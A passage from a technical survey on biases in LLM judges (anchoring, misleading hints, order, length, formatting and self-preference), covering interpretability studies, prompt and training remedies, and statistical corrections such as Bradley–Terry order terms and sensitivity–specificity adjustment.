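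Uncertainty may therefore be a sign that an answer is vulnerable without being the cause. Or steering may have raised the model's confidence without giving it the knowledge that normally comes with confidence. The test did not include option order or numerical anchors.

Reasoning before answering reduced Tulu 3 8B's cue-following more on arithmetic, where the model can work out the answer again, than on questions that depend on knowledge. The rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

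Another approach is to weaken the model's attention to the cue. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting this attention to a tenth of its usual strength removed 75% of the extra wrong answers caused by incorrect hints. It also removed 76% of the accuracy gained from correct hints, so it reduced the influence of both kinds of hint about equally.

### The route of an anchor

Owusu and colleagues traced how a number from a slot machine affects Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components. Because there are too many connections to patch one at a time, they estimated each patch's effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change in a value would alter the result.

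They then tested these estimates by real patching. They kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the prompt without the anchor, took everything else from the prompt with the anchor, and measured how much of the anchor's effect disappeared. They measured the effect as the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the anchor's logit.

Among the top 5% of connections, between 66% and 71% were the same for low and high anchors, and connections chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The model may use some of these connections for any multiple-choice question. Random sets of connections did much worse, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

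The important connections changed more with instruction tuning. In the pretrained Qwen, the top 5% of connections for low anchors removed 92% of the anchor's effect, while the top 5% taken from the tuned version removed 29%. A correction based on particular connections may therefore stop working after further training.

The pretrained models already had the anchoring bias. Low and high anchors moved the pretrained Qwen's average answer by 11% and 13% of the range of options, respectively, somewhat less than in the tuned version.

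### Directions for biased scores

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They added seven kinds of cue to the answers, including a model's name, an invented reference, extra words and a note about earlier reviewers. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had much smaller effects.

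The largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B was 1.56 points, and it came from a note saying that most reviewers had been dissatisfied. A judge could reasonably treat that as evidence, so some of the drop may not be bias.

Xu and colleagues then compared the hidden states of answers with and without each cue in three open judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. For three of the unfavourable cues, they added the difference to an ordinary answer's hidden state, which reproduced the biased scores. Subtracting it from a cued answer's hidden state brought the score back close to normal. A random vector of the same length had about a tenth of the effect or less.

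The directions were partly specific to each cue. Using a different cue's direction produced 40% to 50% of the matching direction's effect, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times that of a random vector. The part they share may just lower scores in general. Xu and colleagues conclude that these directions are sufficient to produce the bias, but don't claim that the judges normally use them.

The directions also helped predict which cued answers would lose at least one point. On three sets of questions the predictor had not seen, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. This result is correlational, but it could help flag doubtful scores.

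### One mechanism or several?

All three studies found that similar biases partly depend on the same parts of the model. Low and high anchors act through many of the same connections, four kinds of misleading hint act through many of the same attention heads, and cues that affect scores have overlapping but distinct directions. None of the studies compared option order, anchors and scoring cues in the same experiment, so they can't show whether a single mechanism produces all of these biases.

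All three studies include Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so we can roughly compare where the effects appear. The anchor's influence runs mostly through the first half of the layers, as Huang and colleagues also found with a different method. The main attention heads for misleading hints are in layers 15 to 20. Steering a judge's scores generally worked best in layers 15 to 31.

Despite these differences, the studies may have found different stages of one process rather than separate mechanisms, since a model has to read a detail before it can use it. Gupta and colleagues also searched only layers 10 to 22 of Llama, so they would have missed any important heads in the earliest layers.

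### Steering a judge away from its own answers

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama judged its own summaries of news articles against GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better, and the researchers discarded pairs in which order changed the verdict.

They made one steering vector from the difference between average hidden states for biased and unbiased verdicts. They made another by adjusting a vector until the judge stopped choosing its own summary. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on the panel's choices. The percentages of verdicts that changed were:

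| Method | Own summary, panel disagreed | Own summary, panel agreed | Other summary, panel agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Average difference, authors named | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

Only the verdicts in the first column should have changed. The average-difference vector reversed 97% of them, but it also reversed about 90% of the judge's justified choices of its own summary. It mostly pushed the judge towards the other summary, regardless of which was better. Fine-tuning corrected half as many verdicts but wrongly changed far fewer.

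Even the 97% may not be an improvement. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with only 43.8% of those in the first column. If they always picked one of the two summaries, they sided with the supposedly biased judge in the other 56.2%. Reversing nearly all of the judge's verdicts would then leave more of them wrong than right by human standards.

### Larger models

These results may not fully apply to larger models. Qwen2.5 14B followed the same kinds of misleading hints as smaller models, but patching its eight most important heads restored only 44% of its answers, compared with 85% in the 7B version. The mechanism may be more spread out in larger models, which would make it harder to remove by changing a few heads.

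Gupta and colleagues compared versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and found that reinforcement learning did not strengthen the effect of cues. But the training changed this model's weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Outsiders have only behavioural evidence about closed models. Xu and colleagues found that unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores less than those of any other judge they tested, but they could not check whether its hidden states contained the same directions.

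## Which prompts and procedures reduce the biases?

Nobody outside the company can edit the internal state of a closed judge. Users can still change the prompt, swap the texts or ask several judges, and developers can train a judge to be more consistent. The remedies work in six ways:

| Remedy | How it works | Model calls per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Leave out the old score, the author's name or the formatting | 1 |
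| Balance the cue | Show the texts in both orders, or in a random order | 2, or 1 for a random order |
| Warn the judge | Tell it to ignore the cue | 1 |
| Require reasoning | Have it analyse the texts before giving a verdict | 1, with a longer reply |
| Combine verdicts | Take a majority vote of several judges or runs | 1 per vote |
| Train for consistency | Reward correct verdicts that survive a swap | 1 or 2, after the cost of training |

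Removing the cue that causes a bias is the surest remedy, because a cue that isn't in the prompt can't affect the judge's output. Order bias needs a different remedy because two texts shown together have to appear in some order.

### What swapping does to accuracy

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs and wrong both times on 10, and its verdict flips on the other 30. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each flipped pair is right. The judge's accuracy depends on what the evaluator does with those pairs:

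| Treatment of the 30 flips | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use one random order | 75 of 100, on average | 75% |
| Call them ties worth half a point | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Count them as errors | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60 of 70 | 86% |

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports consistent accuracy, which uses the strict rule that a judge must be right in both orders for a pair to count as correct. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. Both would score 50% if each pair were shown once, in a random order. The 86% is also hard to compare with the other figures because it leaves out the pairs that were hardest for the judge.

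Swapping the answers stops order from favouring either side and shows which verdicts depend on order, but it doesn't make a judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open judges on JudgeBench. Verdicts from the original order were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after swapping, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped, so neither order was more reliable on those. Repeating the original order changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while swapping changed between 19 and 47.

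Randomizing the order of answers takes no extra compute and is enough when only the average matters, as in a ranking of models based on thousands of comparisons. Individual verdicts can still depend on order, but no model benefits from it on average. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomized the order for each call when judges ranked five answers. The answer in any given position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to an even 20%.

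Counting a verdict as a tie whenever it changes after the answers are swapped can leave few usable verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, on 1,120 pairs, verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Under this rule, Llama 3 8B would return a tie on about three-quarters of the pairs.

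An evaluator could save calls by swapping the answer order only for pairs whose verdict is likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's hidden state just before its first verdict. Its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.85, higher than that of a predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its answer probabilities, the lengths of the answers and its first choice. They did not test how many calls this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's weights.

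### Asking the judge to ignore the order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends swapping, using several judges, requiring detailed reasons and telling the judge not to let order influence it. Xu and colleagues, who showed that judges favour certain places in a rubric's list of scores, tested some of this advice. They estimated the strength of that preference under different prompts, averaged over six open-weight judges and two sets of texts:

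| Prompt | Strength of the order preference, relative to the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Scores described in a paragraph instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Judge sees its first score and scores again | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

The instruction made almost no difference. The worked examples helped most, but a significant preference remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. For GPT-OSS-20B on stories, the bias fell sharply from low to medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

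Warnings can work better against other cues. A warning about prior scores stopped GPT-4.1 from adjusting its grades to match how high or low the prior score was, although its grades still fell.

### A comparison of remedies

The broadest comparison comes from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which has the same main title as Shi and colleagues' study of position bias. Soumik tested eight remedies and a plain prompt on five judges between April and June 2025. The main results cover four of the remedies:

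- swapping, with a tie if the two verdicts disagree (two calls)
- a rubric with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 (one call)
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict (one call)
- a combination of all three (two calls)

The first test used 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts. The percentages of verdicts that matched the human ones were:

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
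|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Testing four remedies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. Even if no remedy worked, about one of the 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Soumik used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

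In a regression that allowed for some questions being harder than others, five gains had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after the correction. Those three came from the combined remedy for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5 points), and from reasoning for Claude (7.3 points). The gain from swapping for Flash had the next-lowest p-value, 0.004, which was above its threshold of about 0.003. Under McNemar's test, a simpler paired test, Claude's gain from reasoning also has a p-value of 0.004, so only the two gains from the combined remedy remain significant. No remedy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, although 400 pairs are too few to reliably detect a gain below 4 or 5 points.

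Flash with the combined remedy scored highest and cost about $0.001 per evaluation, compared with $0.015 for Claude. The lower price is a better reason to choose it than its 1.5-point lead, which is well within the margin of error.

Some of the improvement may come from Flash declaring more ties, which rose from 4% of pairs with the plain prompt to 16% with the combined remedy. People had called 24% of the pairs ties, so a judge that never declares one can't score above 76%. Claude's gain from reasoning has a different source, because its ties fell from 24% to 4% while its agreement with people rose.

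#### Why swapping lowered the scores on LLMBar

Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
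| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Swapping lowered every judge's score. The drops for Llama (6.5 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.5) and GPT-4o (11.1) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, as did Claude's 13-point gain from reasoning.

The scoring rule explains the losses from swapping. Soumik counted a tie as wrong whenever the correct label named a winner, and every LLMBar pair has a winner. Swapping either keeps the original verdict or turns it into a tie, so a wrong verdict stays wrong and a right one may be lost. Apart from random variation between runs, swapping therefore can't raise the score on such a test.

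This is the drop from 75% to 60% in the earlier example. GPT-4o's loss implies that about 11% of its verdicts were right in the original order and flipped after the swap. If it was equally accurate in both orders, about 22% of its verdicts flipped in total. Giving ties half a point would remove most of the loss. Soumik rejects half-credit because many applications need a definite verdict, but these applications could break ties at random and get the same average accuracy as with half-credit.

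#### Order, length and formatting

Soumik measured individual biases with pairs that should end in a tie. For position bias, the two answers were identical, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. The bias was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer, and he calls it negligible. But on MT-Bench, swapping the answers raised GPT-4o's ties from 4% to 21%, so order still decided many of its verdicts. *BayesJudge* also found a strong preference for the second summary in Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model than any Soumik tested.

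The length bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one. The extra text in the longer answer was meant to add no new facts.

| Judge | Plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
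| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, the Gemini and Llama judges preferred longer answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Claude gave only six more verdicts for the shorter answer out of 50, so its lean could be due to chance. The combined remedy, which gave the best results on MT-Bench, moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. A prompt that asks for a detailed analysis may lead a judge to reward detail more.

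Formatting had the largest effect. Four judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning lowered the score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but swapping the order of the answers hardly changed the scores. Soumik recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging.

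### Combining several judges

A panel can strengthen a bias that its members share. Suppose three judges compare two equally good answers in the same order, and each independently picks the first 70% of the time. The probability that at least two pick it is

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3\approx0.78$$

The panel picks the first answer more often than any of its members does. If the order is randomised separately for each judge, each answer wins half the time.

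Averaging scores across different rubric orders helps more than repeating the same order. Xu and colleagues improved agreement with human ratings by averaging scores from ten balanced orders of a rubric. Ten runs in the same order achieved only 8% of that improvement, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so three to five calls in random orders are probably enough.

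Another option is to estimate each judge's order bias when combining the votes. *DIAL* (2026) does this with a panel of five judges. Its results stayed stable when the researchers added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content, while methods that did not account for order got worse.

A panel of judge models from several companies also limits the influence of any one judge's self-preference, but it won't remove biases that the judges share, such as the general preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found.

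### Training for the same verdict in both orders

A developer can also train a judge to resist order effects. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained a judge with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of good and bad answers. The judge normally earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, but in another version it earned the reward only if its verdicts were correct with the answers in both orders.

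The table shows results for judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, tested on answers to questions with checkable solutions. The pointwise judge scored each answer separately, so it could rate two answers as tied, but swapping their order could not reverse its preference.

| Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Flips or ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 |
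| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Showing both orders in training barely changed the flip rate, but the consistency reward cut it by 8 points. Average accuracy in a single order did not improve (58.8% without the reward, 58.3% with it), so the reward turned some flips into consistently right verdicts and others into consistently wrong ones.

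The pointwise judge's lead is also smaller than it looks. If each tie counted as half a point, it would score 53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judges in a single order. It needs two calls to compare two answers, but only ten to score ten answers, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, linked the two orders more directly. Their training method makes 32 attempts at each pair, 16 in each order, and reinforces the attempts that do better than average. It measures each attempt's reward $R$ against both the average of all 32 and the average for its own order:

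$$\text{advantage}=\frac{R-\bar R_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}}+\frac{R-\bar R_{\text{order}}}{\sigma_{\text{order}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the judge is right 14 times out of 16 when the better answer comes first, but only 4 times out of 16 when it comes second. A correct verdict then has an advantage of about 1.3 in the easy order and 2.6 in the hard one, so training concentrates on the hard order.

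On JudgeBench, a judge with 7 billion parameters had these results, in percent. The last column follows from the other two, with half of the flips counted as right:

| Training | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders | Right in one random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 |
| Balanced orders | 52.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Every pair in both orders, with twice the training | 51.7 | 77.7 | 62.9 |
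| Both orders as one group | 56.9 | 81.1 | 66.3 |

Position consistency rose by 12 points, but accuracy in one random order rose by less than 2. The share of consistently wrong verdicts also rose, from about 20% to 24%. Training on reasoning problems lowered the judge's score on a test of helpfulness and safety from 83.3% to 77.8%.

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, applied a consistency reward to a model that judges images and text. Before this, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the correct answers were balanced. Afterwards it picked them almost equally often, but that doesn't show how many verdicts still flipped when the answers were swapped.

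*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges without human labels by rewarding them for agreeing with their own current and past verdicts. Consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 50.0% to 56.1% for Qwen3 4B and from 54.3% to 56.9% for Qwen3 8B. The reward compares attempts at the same prompt, so it doesn't directly penalise a judge that always prefers the first answer.

Judges with specialised training can still be sensitive to the order of the responses they compare. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order changed the accuracy of one trained judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following test. The paper's own judge, trained with random orders, remained stable.

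Taking the majority of several verdicts can still improve a trained judge, but it takes more compute. Whitehouse and colleagues took the majority of 32 sampled verdicts, which raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points on their main benchmark. For *J4R*, a majority of 30 raised consistent accuracy from 56.9% to 64.9%. The strict rule for consistent accuracy probably makes the *J4R* gain look larger, because voting removes random flips.

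### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on the bias and on how people will use the verdicts:

| Bias | Suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Order of two texts | A random order for rankings, both orders when each verdict matters | Flips need a scoring rule, chosen in advance |
| A slight preference hidden by order | Many samples in both orders at a higher temperature | Can take hundreds of calls per pair |
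| Order of multiple-choice options | Several rotations, or PriDe if token probabilities are available | PriDe leaves most flips in place |
| Order of scores in a rubric | Three to five random orders | Improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges |
| An earlier score or irrelevant number | Leave it out | The number may sometimes be useful evidence |
| The author's name | Hide it | The style may still reveal the author |
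| Formatting | Put both texts in the same format | Readers may value good formatting |
| Self-preference | Use judges unrelated to the models under test | Developers may not disclose which models are related |
| Length | Adjust the results statistically, as AlpacaEval does | Longer answers may really be better |

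## Can the biases be predicted and corrected statistically?

Researchers can estimate a model's bias and subtract it from the results if two conditions hold. The bias must be stable, so that its size on some items, tasks and model versions predicts its size on others. The data must also let researchers separate the bias from quality, just as the owner of a bathroom scale needs an object of known weight to discover that it reads too high. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Order effects are usually identified, but the effects of length and style often are not.

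### Adding order to a Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise verdicts into a score $\theta$ for each text. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

One text's score minus another's equals the log-odds that the first text wins, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability of winning. Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time.

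To allow for order, we add a constant $\kappa$ to the score of whichever text comes first. The log-odds that A wins are then

$$\theta_A-\theta_B+\kappa\ \text{ (A first)},\qquad \theta_A-\theta_B-\kappa\ \text{ (A second)}$$

Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The order effect is half their difference, 0.49, and the difference in quality is half their sum, 0.90, which corresponds to a corrected win rate of 71%.

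A plain average of 80% and 60% gives almost the same answer, 70%. The two methods differ more when the order effect is strong. If A wins 99% of the time when first and 50% when second, the plain average is 74.5%, but the model's corrected win rate is 91%. The 91% figure is right only if order adds a constant to the log-odds.

A judge doesn't have to see every pair in both orders. *DIAL*, the method for combining several judges' votes, comes with a proof of which comparisons are enough. For example, a judge might compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, always in that order, and pick the first text 62% of the time in each case. When we add the three log-odds, the qualities cancel:

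$$(\theta_A-\theta_B+\kappa)+(\theta_B-\theta_C+\kappa)+(\theta_C-\theta_A+\kappa)=3\kappa$$

All the log-odds are 0.49, so $\kappa$ is 0.49 and the three texts are equally good. But if a study compares every model only with one baseline, and always puts the baseline second, a preference for the first answer has the same effect on the results as a weak baseline.

### Is the order effect stable?

Two studies from 2026 fitted an order term for some of the same judges. *BayesJudge* used news summaries, while Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, used short overviews of the Moon. Negative numbers mean a preference for the second text:

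| Judge | News summaries | Overviews of the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.08 |

The two scales may not match exactly, but the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 is too large for that to matter much. Subtracting its order effect on summaries from its verdicts on the overviews would create a strong bias where there was almost none. GPT-4o-mini looks stable in the table, but it favoured the first answer when Yagubyan had it judge competing answers to questions.

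The effect can also vary within a task. Yagubyan found no significant overall preference for either position in GPT-4.1-mini, which favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions. But for both judges in that study, order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 individual questions. A single constant for each judge can't correct for effects that point in different directions on different questions, or for a position preference that reverses with the quality of the options, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

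*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows the same problem with one model and two political science studies. The order of the statements changed the model's choice in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the other. The model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study but had almost no lean in the other. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner in 98.6% of cases, so random variation was small.

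It is therefore safer to estimate the order effect from the same comparisons that need correcting than to use a value from elsewhere. PriDe nearly does this by estimating letter preferences from a sample of the same test. New model versions can also make a correction obsolete. For example, the 2024 models gave human experts higher trust ratings, but this difference had mostly disappeared by 2026.

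### Why length is harder to correct

The obvious way to correct for length is to add another term to the model. If $x$ is 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one, and $c$ is the advantage a judge gives to length, the log-odds that A beats B when A comes first are

$$\theta_A-\theta_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)+\kappa$$

The trouble is that a text can appear first in one comparison and second in another, but its length never changes. Suppose A and C are long and B is short. These two sets of scores predict exactly the same verdicts:

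| Text | Quality if length adds 1 point | Quality if length adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B (short) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (long) | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If we ignore order, A beats B 62% of the time in both columns, since 1.0 + 1 − 1.5 and 2.0 − 1.5 are both 0.5. The predictions for the other pairs also match, even though B is the best text in the first column and the worst in the second. In general, we can add any amount $\delta$ to the quality of every long text and subtract $\delta$ from $c$ without changing any prediction, so we can estimate only the apparent quality, $\theta+cx$, from the verdicts.

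Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from four open judges. They fixed the length effect at different values, refitted everything else, and compared how well the statistical model explained the verdicts. The fit was identical to four decimal places at every value. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about the length effect. The researchers note that this limit is well known in the statistics of psychological testing, but they are concerned that people who correct LLM judges report the length effect as if they had measured it.

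Self-preference has a similar problem. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a Bradley–Terry model with terms for order, length and each judge's affinity for each model, to give every model a score that doesn't depend on which judges evaluated it. With only one judge, however, a model's quality and the judge's affinity for it always appear as a sum, so they can't be estimated separately. Using several judges can reveal how their affinities differ, but it can't separate a preference they all share from quality.

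Length-controlled AlpacaEval can estimate the effect of length only because it assigns each model a single strength, regardless of how long its answers are. This assumes that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones for reasons other than length.

### What a prior assumes

A statistical program will still produce a single value for the length effect if the researcher adds a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are likely. Xu and colleagues used a common prior under which quality is unrelated to length. With 30 texts, half of them long, the estimated length effect is about 99% of the gap in average apparent quality between the long and short texts. The correction subtracts this estimate, which leaves the two groups with almost the same average quality even if the long texts really are better.

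To test the correction on texts of known quality, the researchers assembled overviews of the Moon from six statements each. Each statement was true or false, and they defined an overview's quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the overviews, independently of quality. Each set had 30 overviews, exactly five of which contained only true statements. Recall is the share of those five that rank in the top five by the judge's verdicts.

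The table shows some of the 15 judges. The elaboration effect is the value of $c$ for the empty clauses, as chosen by the prior:

| Judge | Sets | Elaboration effect | Recall, order and style ignored | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
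| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Recall at the top rose by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheaper judges. The gain was statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, because the researchers' test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 with five sets or fewer. Seven of the strongest judges already found all five correct overviews, so a correction could not improve their recall. They could still be biased. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had an order effect of +1.36, but this did not favour any particular overview because the judges saw every pair in both orders.

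Swapping the order of the answers and taking a majority vote left the cheaper judges' average recall at 0.61, because it did not remove their preference for elaborate answers. A simpler correction, which removes the part of each score that correlates with length, matched the full model's 0.85.

The correction worked here because the researchers assigned the empty clauses independently of quality, which made its assumption true. On SummEval, where people rated the longer summaries higher, correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it lowered recall from 0.58 to 0.52. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of texts. Correcting a simulated judge that had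 no bias also lowered recall, from 0.86 to 0.79.

### Getting the missing information

A better experiment can remove the need for this assumption. Xu and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each overview, both containing the same six statements. When a judge compares the two versions of one overview, their qualities cancel, and the log-odds with the long version first are just $c+\kappa$. Showing the pair in both orders then separates $c$ from $\kappa$.

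The 48 sets of verdicts came from this design. At first, the researchers had analysed them as if every version had a separate quality. When they gave both versions of an overview the same quality score, the verdicts did contain evidence about the length effect, and the amount grew from 10.8 units with 8 overviews to 172.7 with 40. (One unit, or nat, means that the best value makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as the worst value tested.)

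The two versions must be equal in quality, which is easier to arrange with a list of facts than with an essay. The result also applies only to the kind of extra text the researchers added. In a separate test with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer every time but penalised obvious filler, so a length effect measured on one kind of padding could have the wrong sign for another.

Trusted labels are another way to get the missing information. Before applying a length correction, an evaluator can collect some verdicts from people or a strong judge and check whether the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores. Xu and colleagues simulated this check 6,000 times for each number of labels. With ten or more labels, no correction passed the check on data where length was a genuine sign of quality. However, those trials covered only 60 sets of texts,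 so the check could still wrongly pass a correction on as many as 6% of such sets.

With 40 labels, the check approved the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality, and average recall was 0.76 instead of the possible 0.85. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as running GPT-4o-mini on a well-chosen selection of comparisons. The labels and the run together still cost less than the $0.28 needed to reach a slightly higher recall with GPT-5.1, and an evaluator can reuse the labels on similar texts.

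### Correcting a score with human labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's average score without a model of what causes its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of right answers it marks as right, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong.

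If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $p$ of its answers, made up of right answers that it recognises and wrong answers that it misses:

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model with a true accuracy of 50% gets a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. The judge flatters the weak model, slightly underrates the strong one, and shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18. Solving the equation for $\theta$ reverses this:

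$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the weak model, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, as it should.

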